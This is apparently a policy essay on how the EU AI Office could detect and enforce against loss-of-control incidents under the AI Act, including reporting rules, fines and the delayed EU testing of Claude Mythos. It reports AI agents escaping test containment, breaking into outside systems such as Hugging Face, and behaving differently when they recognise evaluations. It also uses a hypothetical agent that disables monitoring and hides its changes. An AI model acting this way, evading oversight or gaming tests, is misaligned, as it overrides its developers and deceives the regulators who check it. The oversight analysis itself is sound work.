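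The best argument for the present rule is that a dangerous escape will usually cause one of the listed harms before long, triggering the duty to report, and that a small regulator is better off with a few serious reports than thousands of trivial ones. The order of events in 2026 counts against this argument. Agents were using DseWiki and RubyGems in May, and the traffic on DseWiki stopped on 2 July, nine days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. If a regulator had heard in May that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet and coordinating there, it could have asked what the company was doing about it. OpenAI might not have known enough to answer, but the question would have given it a reason to investigate.

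### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. DseWiki fits this definition reasonably well, since agents were looking for security flaws in a live website. But signatories have no deadline for reporting near misses. The Office gets data on them in other ways, such as through a revised Model Report, or through later reports on a serious incident if the near misses seem connected to it. It might therefore have learned about DseWiki only after a related serious incident had happened.

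*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. EU aviation law already works roughly this way. Pilots must report a dangerous near-collision even if both aircraft land safely, because the same mistake may kill people next time.

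Whether reports would overwhelm the Office depends on where legislators set the threshold. They could require a report whenever an agent gets into a computer system that its developer did not assign to it. Anthropic found six such break-ins in 141,006 test runs, a manageable number. All of the summer's incidents would have qualified, including the two from May. That threshold would miss misbehaviour inside a test, such as a model deliberately performing below its ability, but such findings fit better in Model Reports because they need more explanation than an incident form allows.

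Reporting a near miss also requires evidence of it, and OpenAI lost some when staff rebuilt the crashed server in early July. According to act legal, the Commission worries that signs of a coming incident are scattered and easily lost by the time a provider realises what has happened. The Code requires signatories to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't protect logs that nobody recognised as relevant. GovAI proposes that the rules specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. The agents on DseWiki named OpenAI themselves, but other agents might not name their developer.

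GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties. This would matter more for near misses than for disasters, since a company can often keep a near miss secret. The usual objection is that a careless company could avoid those penalties by confessing promptly. Legislators could limit the protection to the failure to prevent a single event, so that a company that reported the same fault three times without fixing it would no longer be protected.

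OpenAI has moved some way in this direction voluntarily. In mid-September it disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. According to Infobae, OpenAI aims to develop criteria, which other developers could also use, for misalignment that emerges in training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI can change these criteria at any time, and they do not help the Office learn of incidents that a developer chooses not to report.

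### What else reaches the Commission

In November, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave four journalists her reasons for a new round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. She said that companies do report incidents, but that the reports don't give the Commission an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she added that the Commission has sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

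Her remark about the companies matters most. Larger fines might help if developers were hiding incidents. If they don't know about them, they need better monitoring, and the reporting duty can do little until they have it. GovAI similarly found that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government testers, companies that the agents had breached, and disclosures by the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

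Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the Office has opened of its own. One of them, the complaints tool, lets anyone complain about a suspected violation by an AI system under the Office's authority. It is of no use here because it excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55, which include managing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents.

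The channel for downstream providers covers those articles. Under Article 89(2), a company that builds a product on another developer's general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if it suspects that developer has broken the rules. Such a company may notice that a model has started to ignore instructions, and it has a commercial reason to care. But the people who run DseWiki were not downstream providers. They and Ruby Central could write to the Office like anyone else, but neither official complaint channel is for outsiders whose systems an escaped agent has entered.

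The whistleblower tool is more promising. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They don't have to establish that a serious incident has occurred, so this may be the only one of the three channels through which the Office could learn of a near miss from inside a laboratory. It would suit a worried member of the OpenAI team that looked into the alert of 27 June. Enough current and former staff of AI companies have voiced concerns in public to suggest that some would use it.

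People who use the tool have limited protection against retaliation. The Code mentions not retaliating against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risk, but only as one item in an "and/or" list, which makes it closer to an example than a commitment. The EU's whistleblower directive probably doesn't cover an engineer in San Francisco either, so her best protection is anonymity, which may be hard to keep on a small team where only a few people saw the alert.

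## The 2026 information requests and the enforcement powers behind them

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and answers from any provider of a general-purpose model, without waiting for a company to report an escape or for an engineer to describe one anonymously. It first used this power three weeks later.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A note on Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that Virkkunen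 wrote about the Commission's enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th, so the later date may come from her post.

The Commission put the total at more than 30 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Virkkunen, about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) both give more than 30 for copyright alone. Virkkunen's figures are safer to use because she is the commissioner in charge and they add up to roughly the Commission's total. Some companies may have received both sets of questions, since Mätzler describes those on Article 55 as additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk.

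The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. Some developers got no letter because the Office had already been in close contact with them. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks. About two thirds of the first letters concerned copyright, which has no bearing on loss of control.

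Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy relaying a report by Euractiv, lists what the safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by other AI systems;
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

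The item on theft by other AI systems comes closest to loss of control, since an agent that copied out a model's weights would be a case of it. None of the published descriptions mentions how companies contain agents during tests, although containment failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office may have avoided the subject because its authority over models in testing is disputed. It may also have been satisfied with what the companies were telling it informally. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, and that the Commission would see whether to follow up more formally.

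The letters also came with guidance on how the Commission expects companies to arrange external evaluations. Virkkunen said the Commission included the guidance because the most advanced models were becoming harder to assess. In her view, these evaluations need a high level of expertise and enough time.

### The questions of 6 November

On Friday 6 November, fourteen weeks after the official's remark, the Commission formally followed up on the incidents by sending further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, citing Virkkunen's briefing in Lisbon, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what kind had taken place in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since.

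The question about Europe matters because the Commission's authority over the incidents depends partly on their effect on the EU market. If the answers showed that agents had damaged companies in France or Germany, the Commission would have a much stronger case for acting on the summer's events.

Uuk, citing a report in Rapporteur, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question could matter more for future cases than any about the summer. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had left messages and written reasoning that people, or at least another model, could read. If newer models leave less of this behind, the next investigation might establish what the agents did but not why.

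By the time of the briefing, every company had answered the August questions and the Office was analysing the replies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* and other October reports had already called the requests an investigation. Virkkunen's comments suggest this was premature. She told ECO and three other newspapers that the first steps are always requests for information, and that investigations were also possible. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November still described the Commission as gathering information about incidents.

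### Whether a company must answer a "simple" request

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission asked Microsoft in March 2024 about the risks of AI features in its Bing search engine, and two months later it sent a second, legally binding request with a deadline. The Commission announced the second request in *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

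The AI Act makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. A company that ignored the August letter would therefore risk the same maximum fine as one that neglected its safety duties.

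Article 101 allows fines for not answering a request, but the request itself only has to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company could use that omission to contest a fine for silence, but the argument is weak because the power to fine comes from Article 101, not from the warning. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had also announced beforehand that requests would become mandatory in August.

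The Commission can request any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. It can also request information for the Scientific Panel if the panel gives good reasons. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Office may choose to talk to the provider first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

The word "simple" probably came from the rules for finished AI systems, which the July 2026 Omnibus changed. The Office already had exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus extended this to systems built by another company in the same group, and to AI systems within a very large online platform or search engine. The preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, leaves some systems with national authorities, particularly where a specialised regulator already supervises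 the field. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is the obvious example of a system the Office is now responsible for.

The Office can make two kinds of information request for these systems. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer, while a request by formal decision is more serious. The Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people there. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, it can charge a company that has broken the rules the full cost of supervising it.

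The articles on general-purpose models do not give the Office the right to inspect premises or interview staff. It therefore has better means of investigating a chatbot than of investigating how a company trained the underlying model, although the training matters more for loss of control. An official trying to find out why OpenAI let a test continue after the alert of 27 June would want to talk to the team that gave the advice. The Office can question the company in writing, but the answer will come from the company's lawyers. It also cannot simply use an inspection of ChatGPT to look into the training, because the inspection power is for enforcing the rules on finished systems.

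### The steps after a request

Christoph describes the Commission's powers over models as a sequence that escalates. The order isn't strict, however, since each power has its own conditions.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A need to assess compliance, or a reasoned request from the Scientific Panel |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Insufficient information under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
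| 93(1)(b) | Require measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern |
| 93(1)(c) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate |
| 93(3) | Make a company's promises binding | An offer from the company during a structured dialogue |
| 101 | Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach |

Suppose a firm that makes hospital software complains that Tern, the invented coding agent, has started switching off monitoring programs. The Commission asks Tern's developer for its test results. The developer sends results from 200 ordinary tasks, in all of which Tern left the monitoring alone. These results can't rule out that Tern interferes in 1.5 per cent of cases.

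The Commission could now evaluate Tern itself. Under *Article 92*, the Office can do this after consulting the AI Board, if the company's information isn't enough to judge whether it complies or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A risk investigation typically follows a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, but the words "in particular" mean that the Office can investigate without one. Tern's test results would satisfy either ground.

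The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that took effect on 10 August. They entitle it to much more than an ordinary customer's access. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, it can demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries it must handle. This matters for rare behaviour. To be 95 per cent confident that Tern interferes in fewer than one task in a thousand, evaluators would need about 3,000 tasks without a single case:

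3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

If a company allowed only 50 queries a day, such a test would take two months. The rules forbid technical limits that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, because the company could otherwise learn which tests the Office uses and train the next version to pass them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. In judging whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Most people qualified to test the most advanced models have had such dealings. METR, for example, used OpenAI's models free of charge while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. These relationships don't automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take them into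 account.

An evaluation mostly shows how a model behaves. It would show how often Tern interferes with monitoring, but not whether the developer's managers had known about it for months. To find that out, the Commission has to request internal documents under Article 91.

### Orders and promises

If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask Tern's developer to mitigate it, for example by blocking the agent's access to accounts that control monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls this a request, but a company that ignores it risks a fine.

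The same article contains a gap that affects loss of control. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The legislators may have thought that the provision on risk-reducing measures was enough, and for a dangerous model it usually is. But suppose that Tern is harmless and its developer has no procedure for tracking and reporting serious incidents. No evaluation of the model would reveal that, so the Commission would have no finding of serious concern on which to base a request. It could fine the company for breaking Article 55, or persuade it to promise a change, but it has no clear power to order the change.

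The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article's only condition for this is its general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A company could argue that an evaluation must come first here too, because a drastic measure can't need less evidence than a mild one. The wording favours the Commission, but a court would ask whether a less severe measure would have worked. A recital to the Act, reproduced on Springlex, gives providers the procedural rights found in EU product law, including a chance to comment before the authority decides.

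A company can often avoid an order by proposing measures against a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those measures binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour without admitting that they broke the law.

Binding promises might be the Commission's most useful tool for failures like the one in July 2026. It isn't clear that the Commission can order OpenAI to change how it runs internal tests, but OpenAI could offer to do so. For example, it might promise to keep agents off the internet during cybersecurity tests and to tell the Office about any breakout within a day. In *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that companies may knowingly offer more than the Commission could have imposed.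 If the same holds under the AI Act, OpenAI and the Commission could agree on such changes without settling whether the Act covers models in testing.

The disadvantage is that the company writes the first draft of its commitments. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the Office would rather avoid a confrontation. The Commission can reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. It is less clear that the Commission could fine the company for the broken commitment alone, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to carry out a measure "requested" under Article 93, and the company volunteered the commitment.

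### Urgent orders

An evaluation could take months, which is too slow if a model is already escaping its developer's control. Article 5 of the procedural rules lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

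This is the closest the Commission comes to being able to stop a release in advance. If Tern 2's developer reported a week before launch that the agent hid its changes from security teams, and the developer had no safeguards, the Commission could try to block the launch while it investigated.

A company might challenge the legal basis of such an order. Interim measures of this kind appear in the Commission's own procedural rules, and the articles of the Act that authorise those rules let the Commission settle how it conducts evaluations and proceedings for fines. A company could argue that a ban on release is a new power, not a matter of procedure. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, and that the rules only set out when it can do so quickly. That reply is reasonable but might not succeed, and the first company to face an urgent order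 would have good reason to test it in court.

### What a fine would cost

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the relevant rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher.

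For a provider with a turnover of €400 million:

3% × €400 million = €12 million

This is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage sets the maximum fine, which equals about 11 days of sales. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion. He also notes that the limits are higher under the Digital Services Act (6 per cent) and EU data protection law (4 per cent).

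Some press reports, such as the Reuters report in ARY News, mention fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that this rate, the highest in the Act, applies to prohibited practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. It doesn't apply to the duties of model providers. Their limit is 3 per cent, the figure that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, also gave, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, using the 7 per cent rate would put the maximum fine at €3.5 billion instead of €1.5 billion.

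Christoph makes the opposite mistake about information requests, giving a maximum fine of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for a provider that ignores one. That maximum applies to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products. A model provider that ignores a request faces the 3 per cent limit, which covers all four kinds of breach by model providers.

Whether 11 days of sales is enough to deter a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rules. A developer in a close race might think reaching the market a month early was worth more than a possible fine some years later. An order to withdraw the model from Europe would usually be a greater threat, because the company would lose the model's European revenue for as long as the order lasted.

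The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and its outside lawyers can see the Commission's documents. The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The period does not run while a case is before the Court of Justice, so a company can't escape a fine by litigating until the deadline passes.

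These rules don't settle whether the Commission can fine OpenAI over the July attack. The attack ended on 13 July 2026, almost three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's duties had applied since August 2025, but the company could argue that nobody should pay a penalty that wasn't available when the events took place. That is a serious argument in EU law. The Commission would do better to rely on OpenAI's conduct after 2 August, for instance if its risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol still left out the attack or its answer to the questions of 6 November was incomplete.

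A company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court can also review other Commission decisions under the Act, such as an order to withdraw a model. The first such case would be important for regulating loss-of-control risk, whatever the size of any fine, because the judges would probably have to decide what "systemic risk" covers and when the Act begins to apply to a model.

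### Where the powers stop

Under the Act, companies do not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model. EU medicines law, by contrast, requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective before anyone can sell it. The provider of a powerful AI model notifies the Commission and files its reports, and the Commission must find a reason to intervene.

There are good arguments for this arrangement. A licensing authority needs an agreed safety test, and none exists for loss of control. An office with limited staff would either delay every release or approve models it hadn't properly examined, and a careless approval could make customers trust a model too much. The drawback is that nearly all the Commission's powers depend on evidence of risk or of a breach. With ordinary products, such evidence accumulates while the damage is still modest, but if a model learns to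 evade its developer, the most convincing evidence might be its escape.

The strongest measures also apply only to the European market. A recall takes Tern away from customers in Europe, but the developer can keep running it in San Francisco, and a recall won't retrieve copies that have escaped or that people have already downloaded.

The Commission's powers over an unreleased model depend on its disputed reading of the Act. In October Punto Informatico quoted an official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, only after a model has escaped and affected the EU market. If that is right, the Commission could not inspect the test environment before an escape, when an order to cut off internet access would be most useful.

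### Whether the Commission will use them

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the groups that want the EU to check what providers declare about themselves, sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government. The signatories include two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argue that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents that year, and that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. They also ask the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed.

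Virkkunen had given the Commission's view a month earlier. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports her as saying that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, and that the Act's rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. She wasn't answering the letter, but its signatories hardly disagree with her on this point. They accept that the powers exist and want the Commission to use them. The members of the Parliament who complain of legislative gaps object instead that the powers don't go far enough.

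On a page explaining its powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. Companies may speak more openly when they aren't preparing for a legal fight, and OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. But when Virkkunen complained in November that the Commission lacked a full picture, the dialogues had been going on for more than a year, so on her own account they had not been enough, at least for incidents. Sending formal questions was therefore the right step under the Commission's own policy. If the answers leave the picture incomplete, the same policy supports an evaluation.

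The Commission may be moving slowly because the main companies are American. The US administration had already accused it of forcing American firms to sign the Code. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order*, 2026). The episode showed that the US government can interfere with Europe's supply of advanced AI, which gives the Commission a reason not to provoke it.

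The Commission also wants US support for a global agreement on AI. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for one after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Before then, the EU had failed to persuade President Trump. A large fine on OpenAI could make an agreement harder to reach, and Commission officials must know this.

This is all circumstantial. No Commission official has said on record that American pressure has delayed a case, and some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get the November questions, although Virkkunen said that other companies had also had incidents. The pace isn't unusual either. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms, including X and Meta, but according to Christoph none of the early cases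 led to a fine within the first year. In the Bing case, 64 days passed between the first request to Microsoft and the binding one, compared with 74 days between the August requests and the November questions.

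## The delayed testing of Claude Mythos and the Office's capacity to check models

The power to evaluate a model helps only if the Commission can get access to the model and tell from the results whether it is dangerous. In 2026 the EU waited about five months to test Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models, although a British institute with no legal powers over developers had published test results in April.

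### Five months without access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group later grew to about 200 and included the US government. European authorities largely had to wait for access. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, though it had not been able to test the model.

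The Commission also failed to get access to Mythos at first, despite having met Anthropic four or five times by May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports. That month, OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic meanwhile declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as promising that the Commission would use the powers it would gain in August to get access to Mythos if necessary.

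Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality on shared cloud servers, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web (2026).

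The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so EU officials could not have avoided it by flying to San Francisco to test Mythos 5 on Anthropic's premises.

Some early users of the Preview, such as the security company Dragos, kept their access, but ENISA had never received any. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

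| Date in 2026 | Event | Could an EU body test Mythos? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations | No |
| Late May | Anthropic offers access to ENISA | No, the two sides were still negotiating |
| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 | No |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | No |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | Yes, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |

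The US export orders, which AFP's report in The New Indian Express links to the months of delay, explain only part of it. About two of the five months had passed before the first order, and during that time Anthropic decided who could use the model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the two sides argued for months over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and that the US restrictions complicated those talks. Washington later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain for a time.

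Regnier's confirmation in September concerned only ENISA, which has no power under the AI Act to supervise model developers. The Next Web had reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators were struggling to get access to Mythos. ENISA can pass on what it learns, and it already supports the Commission department that contains the Office. But as a cybersecurity agency, it will mostly want to know which software Mythos can break into, and it has much less reason to check whether the model resists being switched off.

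Regnier credited the access to "constructive engagement", so Anthropic apparently gave it voluntarily, five weeks after the Commission could first have demanded it. A formal demand might not have worked any faster. If the US government forbids what the Commission orders, an American company will probably obey its own government and risk a European fine. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the same problem could come up again, and that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

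### How a British institute got there first

The UK AI Security Institute published its assessment of Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced the model. The institute found strong signs that Mythos was significantly better at cyberattacks than earlier models, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. These results cover only one of the abilities an escaping agent would need, so they don't establish whether Mythos poses a loss-of-control risk.

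The UK AI Security Institute got access to Claude Mythos because Anthropic agreed. Such agreement is easier to win when the institute has something to offer, and its skilled testers produce findings a developer can use. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and its research leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that a government Budget committed a further £120 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts initial funding at £100 million for the institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

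Voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it. According to Business Standard's source, the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. The EU has legal powers for dealing with developers that stop cooperating, which is an advantage over the British arrangement, but the Office still needs people who know how to test a model once they have access to it.

### What the tests measure

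If Anthropic gave the Office complete access to its next model, evaluators judging the risk of losing control of it would need to test both its capability to act on its own and its propensity to act against instructions.

In a capability test, researchers tell a model to do something dangerous in a sealed environment and count how often it succeeds. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK institute split self-replication into four steps: getting money and computing power, copying out the model's weights, installing them on new machines, and staying there. They built 20 families of tasks around these steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models they tested, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when they used only the hardest versions. Its success rate on a single attempt could be much lower. That model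 dates from early 2025, long before Mythos.

Testing each step of an escape separately shows how close a model is to completing one. A model that fails only the identity check for renting a server is much closer than one that fails every step, but a test of the complete escape would score both zero. The drawback is that evaluators have to guess which route a model would take. An agent that finds login credentials someone has left online, as one of OpenAI's did in July, doesn't need to pass an identity check.

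In a propensity test, testers give the model ordinary jobs, like Tern's 200 tasks, and watch for behaviour nobody asked for. This is harder to do well than a capability test, because the bad behaviour may be rare and may depend on circumstances the testers didn't think to include.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much a model's behavior can depend on its circumstances. If an evaluator had tested OpenAI's research model alone, on tasks it could finish, it might have looked well behaved. To reproduce the July conditions, the Office would have had to run hundreds of agents at once on problems that may have had no solution, which no normal test plan would have suggested.

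### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-chosen propensity test loses much of its value if the model can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from an evaluation. The samples came from 61 datasets and included both public benchmarks and real use, such as sessions in which an agent browsed the web.

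The score, called AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the human baseline. Both humans and models did better on agent sessions than on chats, which is a problem for loss-of-control tests because they mostly involve agents. Models were also far better than chance at naming what a test was meant to measure.

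The researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can answer the question when asked may never consider it while working. The experiment also did not establish that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

Anthropic's breaches suggest that at least some models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. One of its models stopped attacking when it concluded that its target was real, while Mythos 5 carried on because it took real companies' systems for a simulation. These models behaved worse when they believed they were in a test, so a test can overstate a danger. A test can also hide a danger if a model behaves well only when it believes someone is checking, and this is the worrying case for a regulator.

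Some simple arithmetic shows how much a clean result is worth in that case. Say the Office starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that Tern would switch off monitoring whenever it took a task to be real. A harmless Tern would pass the test. If a harmful Tern never recognised tests, it would fail, and a pass would settle the matter. But if a harmful Tern had an 80 per cent chance of recognising the test and behaving throughout, the chance that Tern was harmful after a pass would be:

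(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08

So the test would have moved the Office's estimate only from 10 per cent to about 8.

Running more tasks helps if the model recognises them one by one and sometimes slips. A harmful Tern that spotted each test 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would have only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200 tasks without giving itself away:

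0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

The 200 tasks would probably share one test environment, with the same odd file names and no real customers. A model that recognized one task as a test might then recognize them all, and the other 199 would add very little evidence.

The Office has some ways to deal with models recognising tests. It can keep its tests secret, so that developers can't train on them and models are less likely to have seen them. It can ask for records of real use, where models are usually not being tested. It can also demand a model's weights under the Commission's procedural rules, and specialists could examine them for internal signs that the model has classified a task as a test. At present evaluators often learn this from the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a clean test result will be even weaker evidence, which is a good reason for the Commission's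 November question about models becoming harder to monitor.

### Staff, money and test environments

These methods require specialists, and published figures for the Office's staff differ. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. A month later, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people, and in October AFP reported about 125 for the whole Office. The figures may differ because they are from different dates or were counted differently. The safety chapter's drafters expected it to cover between 5 and 15 providers, so 36 people would mean between two and seven per provider, including managers, for all four of the Code's specified risks.

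Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such backgrounds are more useful for judging whether a company's test environment can hold an agent than for working out why training led the agent to try to leave. The staff also have some standing as researchers. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a joint study by the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risk without overburdening companies.

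The European Commission estimated in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications that closed on 8 September, that it would fill about 40 enforcement posts over 2027. The specialisms it wants include loss of control and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. However, the 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and all of them depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

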